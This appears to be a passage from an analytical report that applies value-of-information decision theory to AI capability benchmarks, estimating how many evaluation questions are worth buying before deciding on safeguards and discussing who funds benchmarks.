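In an invented example, a new model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. Adding safeguards to a safe model would waste $2 million, and leaving them off a dangerous one would cost $10 million. Without a test, the evaluator should add safeguards, because the expected loss is $1.4 million with them and $3 million without them.

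Suppose a test correctly classifies both safe and dangerous models 90% of the time. In 63% of cases it clears a safe model, which saves $2 million. In 3% of cases it clears a dangerous one, which costs $10 million. On average, the test is worth $1.26 million minus $300,000, or $960,000.

If a missed danger cost $50 million, the same test would be worth nothing. Trusting it would still save $1.26 million on average but would cost $1.5 million in missed dangers, so the evaluator would keep the safeguards whatever the result. In Raiffa and Schlaifer's terms, a result that leaves the original choice unchanged has zero value, so a test has zero value if none of its possible results would change the choice.

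A perfect test would be worth $1.4 million in both versions of the example. The evaluator adds safeguards by default, so a test can help only by showing that the model is safe and doesn't need them. A worse catastrophe therefore makes it harder for a test to change the decision but doesn't make a perfect test more valuable.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much evidence a regulator needs before allowing a model's release. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the regulator needs at least 915 tests that find no harm for a harm rate of 1 in 100, and at least 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000.

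These minimums don't depend on what a test costs. If each test needed a new expert-written item at the earlier price of $1,389 per item, then 915 tests would cost about $1.3 million and 92,097 tests about $128 million. A regulator might reasonably pay $1.3 million for testing, but keep the model restricted without testing it if the price were $128 million.

Clinical research has the same problem. Ades (2004) describes growing interest in using the value of information to decide whether a treatment needs further study.

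### A worked example

In this example, an evaluator must decide whether to add safeguards to a new model. The stakes and probabilities are invented. The threshold is the level of ability at which the two choices are equally good. A wrong choice costs $1 million for each unit of ability between the model and the threshold, so leaving safeguards off a model half a unit above the threshold costs $500,000, as does adding them to a model half a unit below it.

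Before testing, the evaluator's best guess is that the model is exactly at the threshold. The uncertainty follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5, so there is about a 95% chance that the model is within one unit of the threshold. Each question gives 0.25 units of information, and the residual correlation ρ is 0.0008, the estimate for Omni-MATH.

For a choice between two options, Raiffa and Schlaifer give a formula for the value of knowing the model's ability perfectly:

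value of perfect knowledge = k × σ × L(d/σ)

Here k is the stakes per unit, σ is the standard deviation before testing, and d is the distance from the best guess to the threshold. The function L(u) is φ(u) − u × (1 − Φ(u)), where φ(u) is the height of the standard normal curve at u and Φ(u) is the area under the curve to the left of u. When d is zero, L is 0.399, so perfect knowledge is worth $1 million × 0.5 × 0.399, or about $199,500.

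A real test leaves some uncertainty. Its value follows from the same formula, with σ replaced by s, the typical distance that the results will move the best guess:

s = σ × √(σ² / (σ² + v))

The variance v is the squared standard error of the test's ability estimate, including the effect of ρ. For 200 questions, v is 0.0232 and s is 0.478, so the test is worth about $190,800.

| Questions | Value of the test | Average value of each question added since the row above |
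|---|---|---|
| 50 | $172,800 | $3,460 |
| 200 | $190,800 | $120 |
| 800 | $196,300 | $9 |
| No limit | $198,200 | |
| Perfect knowledge | $199,500 | |

The first 50 questions provide 87% of the value of perfect knowledge. They often show which side of the threshold the model is on. When they don't, the model is probably close to the threshold, where a wrong choice loses little value.

If each question costs $1,000, the evaluator should buy 28, because the 28th is worth about $1,050 and the 29th about $990. A set of 28 has an expected net gain of about $130,000, while a set of 200 would cost $9,200 more than it is worth.

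### How high the stakes must be

Many decisions about leading AI models involve far more than $1 million per unit of ability. When the stakes are ten times higher, each question is worth ten times as much, but the evaluator should buy only three or four times as many.

| Stakes per unit of ability | Questions worth buying at $1,000 each |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 28 |
| $10 million | about 110 |
| $100 million | about 380 |
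| $1 billion | about 1,240 |

The 51st question is worth $1,000 if the stakes are about $2.4 million per unit. The stakes would have to be about $29 million per unit for the 201st question to be worth that much, and about $420 million per unit for the 801st.

The biology evaluator from the opening example already has 200 questions, and another 200 would cost $278,000. If the evaluator had to choose the size of the set before seeing any results, the second batch would be worth about $3,600 at stakes of $1 million per unit. The stakes would have to be about $77 million per unit for the batch to be worth its cost.

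But this evaluator has already seen the model score 60%, against an expert score of 55%. If all the questions are equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1, the five-point difference is about 0.2 units of ability. Given the uncertainty before testing, that leaves about a 10% chance that the model is below the threshold. Another 200 questions would rarely change the evaluator's choice, so they are worth only about $770 at stakes of $1 million per unit of ability. The stakes would have to be about $360 million per unit for the questions to be worth buying.

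If the model had scored exactly 55%, the same batch would have been worth $37,200, and stakes of about $7.5 million would have been enough to justify its cost. An evaluator who can order questions in stages should therefore score the model's answers to the first batch before deciding on the next, unless restarting the work is expensive.

### Models far from the threshold

The worked example is unusually favourable to testing because the evaluator starts with no idea which choice is better. In the next table, the evaluator's best guess is further from the threshold and everything else is the same.

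| Distance from the threshold | 50 questions | 200 questions | 800 questions | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $172,800 | $190,800 | $196,300 | $199,500 |
| 0.5 units | $26,700 | $36,500 | $39,700 | $41,700 |
| 1 unit | $1,500 | $3,200 | $3,800 | $4,200 |
| 1.5 units | $30 | $110 | $160 | $190 |

At a distance of one unit, a perfect test would be worth less than the price of five questions, because the evaluator is already about 98% sure of the right choice and the result would rarely change it.

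The rule of stopping when the next question costs more than it adds can fail here, because an evaluator who looks at only one question at a time might never start. A guess one unit from the threshold is confident enough that a very short test could hardly ever overturn it, so the first ten questions are worth about $5 each and the next ten about $35 each.

The evaluator can solve this by comparing the total value with the total cost for several test sizes. At a distance of one unit and a price of $1,000, no set is worth buying until the stakes reach about $32 million per unit. At that point, the evaluator should buy about 45 questions at once.

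### Overlap and other errors

Overlap between questions affects this decision less than you would expect from the number of effective questions. The next table again uses a best guess at the threshold and stakes of $1 million per unit.

| ρ | Effective questions in the first 200 | Value of the first 200 | Value of the next 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | $191,900 | $3,660 |
| 0.0008 | 173 | $190,800 | $3,590 |
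| 0.011 | 63 | $178,000 | $2,870 |

When ρ is 0.011, each effective question in the second batch costs 17 times as much as when ρ is zero, but the value of that batch falls by only about a fifth. An evaluator with less information gains more from each additional unit, which offsets most of the loss.

The correlation matters much more when the evaluator is already fairly sure of the model's ability. If the standard deviation before testing were 0.1 instead of 0.5, raising ρ from 0.0008 to 0.011 would cut the value of the second batch from $4,300 to $1,100.

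Removing errors that come from the judge, the prompt or the gap between questions and real work can be worth more than adding questions. Suppose these errors typically amount to 8 percentage points, or about a third of a unit of ability. With ρ at 0.0008, the first 200 questions are worth about $160,900, and the next 200 add $2,100. Removing the errors would add about $29,900, 14 times as much as those additional questions.

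Removing the error is sometimes cheap, as when a second LLM judge eliminates most of it. If it takes a laboratory trial costing over $500,000, the stakes would have to be much higher than in this example to justify the expense. The calculation also assumes that the evaluator knows roughly how large the error is. An evaluator who ignores the error will overestimate the test's value.

### Borrowing ρ from similar benchmarks

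Nobody can measure ρ for questions that don't exist yet. The researcher who made the Omni-MATH estimate suggests collecting values from many finished benchmarks and checking whether similar ones have similar values. If biology benchmarks did, someone planning a new one could use their average, but the researcher is far from certain that they do.

The existing estimates aren't encouraging. They range from 0.0008 on Omni-MATH to 0.011 on ARC and TruthfulQA, though some of that gap probably comes from differences in method.

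Averaging estimates from several benchmarks would reduce the noise. An estimate from 200 Omni-MATH questions had a standard deviation of about 0.001. If ten benchmarks with 200 questions each had independent errors that large, their average would have a standard error of about 0.0003. The errors would probably not be independent if the same models had taken all ten tests. The average would also be a poor guide to the value for a new benchmark if the true values varied widely between benchmarks.

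A planner could check this by predicting each finished benchmark's ρ from the others. Benchmarks with a similar structure are the best ones to compare. For example, a biology set with four questions on each procedure might resemble another biology set arranged the same way more than one in which every question covers a different procedure.

Even a rough borrowed figure is good enough for a first decision about how many questions to include when the evaluator is very unsure of the model's ability. In the worked example, using 0.0008 when the true figure was 0.011 would overstate the value of the second batch by only about $700, against a price of $278,000. A rough borrowed figure is not good enough to support a claim that a score is accurate to within two or three points.

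### The inputs to a real calculation

A real evaluator would have to replace every invented number above. Some of the replacements exist, at least for certain benchmarks.

| Input | What people have measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each added question | Partial totals for a few benchmarks, and specialists' pay on one platform | How the price changes with the number and difficulty of questions |
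| Information per question | Difficulty and discrimination on several public benchmarks | Values for most private biology and cybersecurity tests |
| Residual correlation ρ | Rough values for mathematics and some general tests | A usable value for specialist biology or cybersecurity |
| Errors that questions can't remove | Disagreement between LLM judges, and one laboratory trial with mid-2025 models | The total error of any one test |
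| Useful life | Dates for some benchmarks, and a comparison of 60 | A reliable forecast for a new set |
| Number of models tested | Each evaluator can count its own past tests | How many future models will be close to the threshold |
| Cost of wrong decisions | Esposito and Zhang list the social value of one more hard question as an open research problem | A dollar figure for missed dangers and needless safeguards |

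Before testing, the evaluator also needs a best guess of the model's ability and a measure, σ, of how uncertain that guess is. Earlier models' results could supply both. If an evaluator had predicted the scores of ten past models, the typical error of those predictions would be a reasonable starting point for σ.

The number of models matters because one set of questions can inform many decisions. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director who is about to give up on a new drug after limited experience. The value of learning the drug's true cure rate is proportional to the number of patients the decision would affect. Similarly, if the evaluator's questions informed ten decisions like the one in the worked example, it would be worth buying about 110 questions instead of 28.

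However, the questions are valuable for those decisions only while the decisions are still in doubt. Once leading models are clearly above the threshold, the questions have little value, even if they still measure the models' ability well.

Waiting for results can also reduce their value. *Sequential Decisions*, a set of university lecture notes, presents a basic theorem of decision theory: if evidence is free and might change a decision, it is always better to wait for it. The theorem assumes that nothing is lost by waiting, which is rarely true in practice. If a company sells a model for 24 months and the results arrive after six, they can improve only the remaining 18 months. If the benefits are spread evenly over the 24 months, the delay reduces the value of the test by a quarter.

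The cost of wrong decisions is the hardest input to supply and one of the most influential. In the worked example, raising the stakes from $1 million to $100 million per unit increases the number of questions worth buying from 28 to about 380. Changing ρ from 0.0008 to zero barely changes that number. Evaluators justifying a budget should probably spend more time estimating the stakes than refining ρ.

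### Scores that change what developers build

So far, we have considered only how questions help inform a choice about a finished model. A benchmark can also affect which models get built, because developers work to raise their scores. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues study this effect in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), using an economic model in which a benchmark's designer chooses how much each question counts and a developer then decides where to invest.

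In the simplest case, the best weight for a question is

weight = x × w / (x + r × s)

Here w is the social value of better performance on the question, and x measures how easily the developer can improve that performance. The noise in the result is s (not the s in the worked example), and r is how much the developer dislikes risk. If r × s equals x, the question should count for only half its social value. Noise reduces the weight because developers are reluctant to invest in improvements that may not show up in the score.

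Haupt and colleagues applied these ideas to widely used public benchmarks. To estimate social value, they used a survey that asked 1,500 workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over or help with. The benchmark questions rarely tested work those workers wanted improved. No mathematics benchmark was among the best choices by this measure.

Workers' preferences are a narrow measure of social value, and the researchers say their measure leaves out consumers, scientific users and safety. For hazardous biology, better performance might even be harmful. Publishing a ranking of models by how well they troubleshoot virus experiments could reward the skill the evaluator is worried about. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting only whether each model passed the threshold, not its score.

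### Do benchmarks repay their cost?

In an interview published by Epoch AI, the host raises the objection that teams now spend millions of dollars on benchmark questions that may last only a year or two. Adamczewski replies that more capable models also make it more important to know what they can do, so the benefits might grow as fast as the costs. If every existing benchmark were saturated, he says, the one team with an unsaturated benchmark would have something extremely valuable.

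The worked example partly supports him. When an evaluator knows almost nothing about a model's ability, the first few dozen questions are worth thousands of dollars each, even when the stakes are modest. But this argument is much stronger for a new benchmark than for a larger version of an existing one.

Burnham suggests measuring spending on benchmarks as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. For a hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue, 0.01% would be $5 million, enough for about 3,600 questions at $1,389 each. The industry could therefore afford many more questions, but this doesn't show that they would be worth buying. A company's revenue may have little to do with how often a test would change a decision about its models.

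He also favours small benchmarks that teams can build quickly. Before building one, a team can give a current model a single task by hand and see how far it gets. Burnham's rule of thumb is that if a model still fails a useful task after someone has spent half a day trying to make it succeed, the task could become a benchmark. Adamczewski would like teams to release their benchmarks early and improve them gradually, as open-source programmers do, instead of polishing them in private for months.

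The value of small sets depends partly on their fixed costs. Suppose an evaluator can afford 500 questions at $1,000 each and faces ten separate decisions like the one in the worked example. Ten sets of 50 questions, one for each decision, would be worth about $1.73 million, while a single set of 500 that informed only one decision would be worth about $195,000. If each set had a fixed cost of $100,000 on top of the cost of its questions, the ten small sets would net $228,000 and the large one would lose $405,000.

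Distinguishing two closely matched models can take thousands of questions, so small sets are a poor choice for this. Small sets also suit public software tasks better than hazardous biology, where gradual release would expose the questions.

A large, expensive benchmark can still disappoint. Adamczewski guesses that OpenAI spent millions of dollars on GDPval, several times the outside estimate of $566,296. He thinks it failed as an early indicator of automation, because models' high scores don't seem to match productivity statistics. Burnham responds that GDPval tests self-contained tasks, and that models really have become much better at those. They disagree about which decisions the score should inform, and more questions of the same kind would not settle that.

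How much funders pay for tests suggests what they think the tests are worth. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes for Humanity's Last Exam, and the UK government awarded a £999,600 contract for cyber ranges. If these funders weighed costs against benefits, they expected at least that much value in return. But they may also have wanted publicity or experience in building tests, and a budget set in advance may not reflect a comparison of costs and benefits.

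### Who pays and who benefits

Esposito and Zhang argue that private organisations spend too little on benchmarks because others share the benefit. Regulators, researchers and customers can all use a public score without paying for the questions. In their model, the producer receives only a fraction α of the benchmark's total value. Spending is best for society as a whole when it continues until another dollar adds only a dollar of total benefit, but the producer stops earlier, when its own share of the added benefit, α times the total, falls to a dollar.

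In the worked example, suppose the stakes for everyone are $100 million per unit of ability and α is 0.1. The producer acts as though the stakes were $10 million and buys about 110 questions instead of 380. The 270 questions it doesn't buy would have cost $270,000 and been worth about $860,000, so society loses about $590,000.

The direction of this result follows from the assumption that α is less than one. Its size depends on α, which Esposito and Zhang say nobody has measured. Their argument is compatible with Adamczewski's, because a benchmark can be worth its rising cost to everyone combined even if it isn't worth it to the organisation that pays.

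They also say that companies may spend too much on tests designed to make their own models look good. A company can influence the results without changing any scores, by choosing which abilities to test and when to retire a set of questions.

A company's incentive to pay for testing depends on whether it must add safeguards when no test has been run. If it must, a test that clears the model saves it money, so it has a strong reason to pay for testing but also a reason to prefer a lenient test. If it can release the model without safeguards, the main benefit of testing is preventing harm to other people, so the company may buy too few questions.

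Esposito and Zhang recommend public funding for independent institutes that keep their current questions secret but publish how they write, check and retire them. They also want regulators to require companies that rely on benchmark scores to disclose how old the tests are and whether they have checked for contamination. They propose a "benchmark observatory" to fill the gaps in the evidence by tracking scores, question difficulty and contamination over time. It could also record ρ and the cost of each usable question, so funders could estimate the value of another batch before paying for it.
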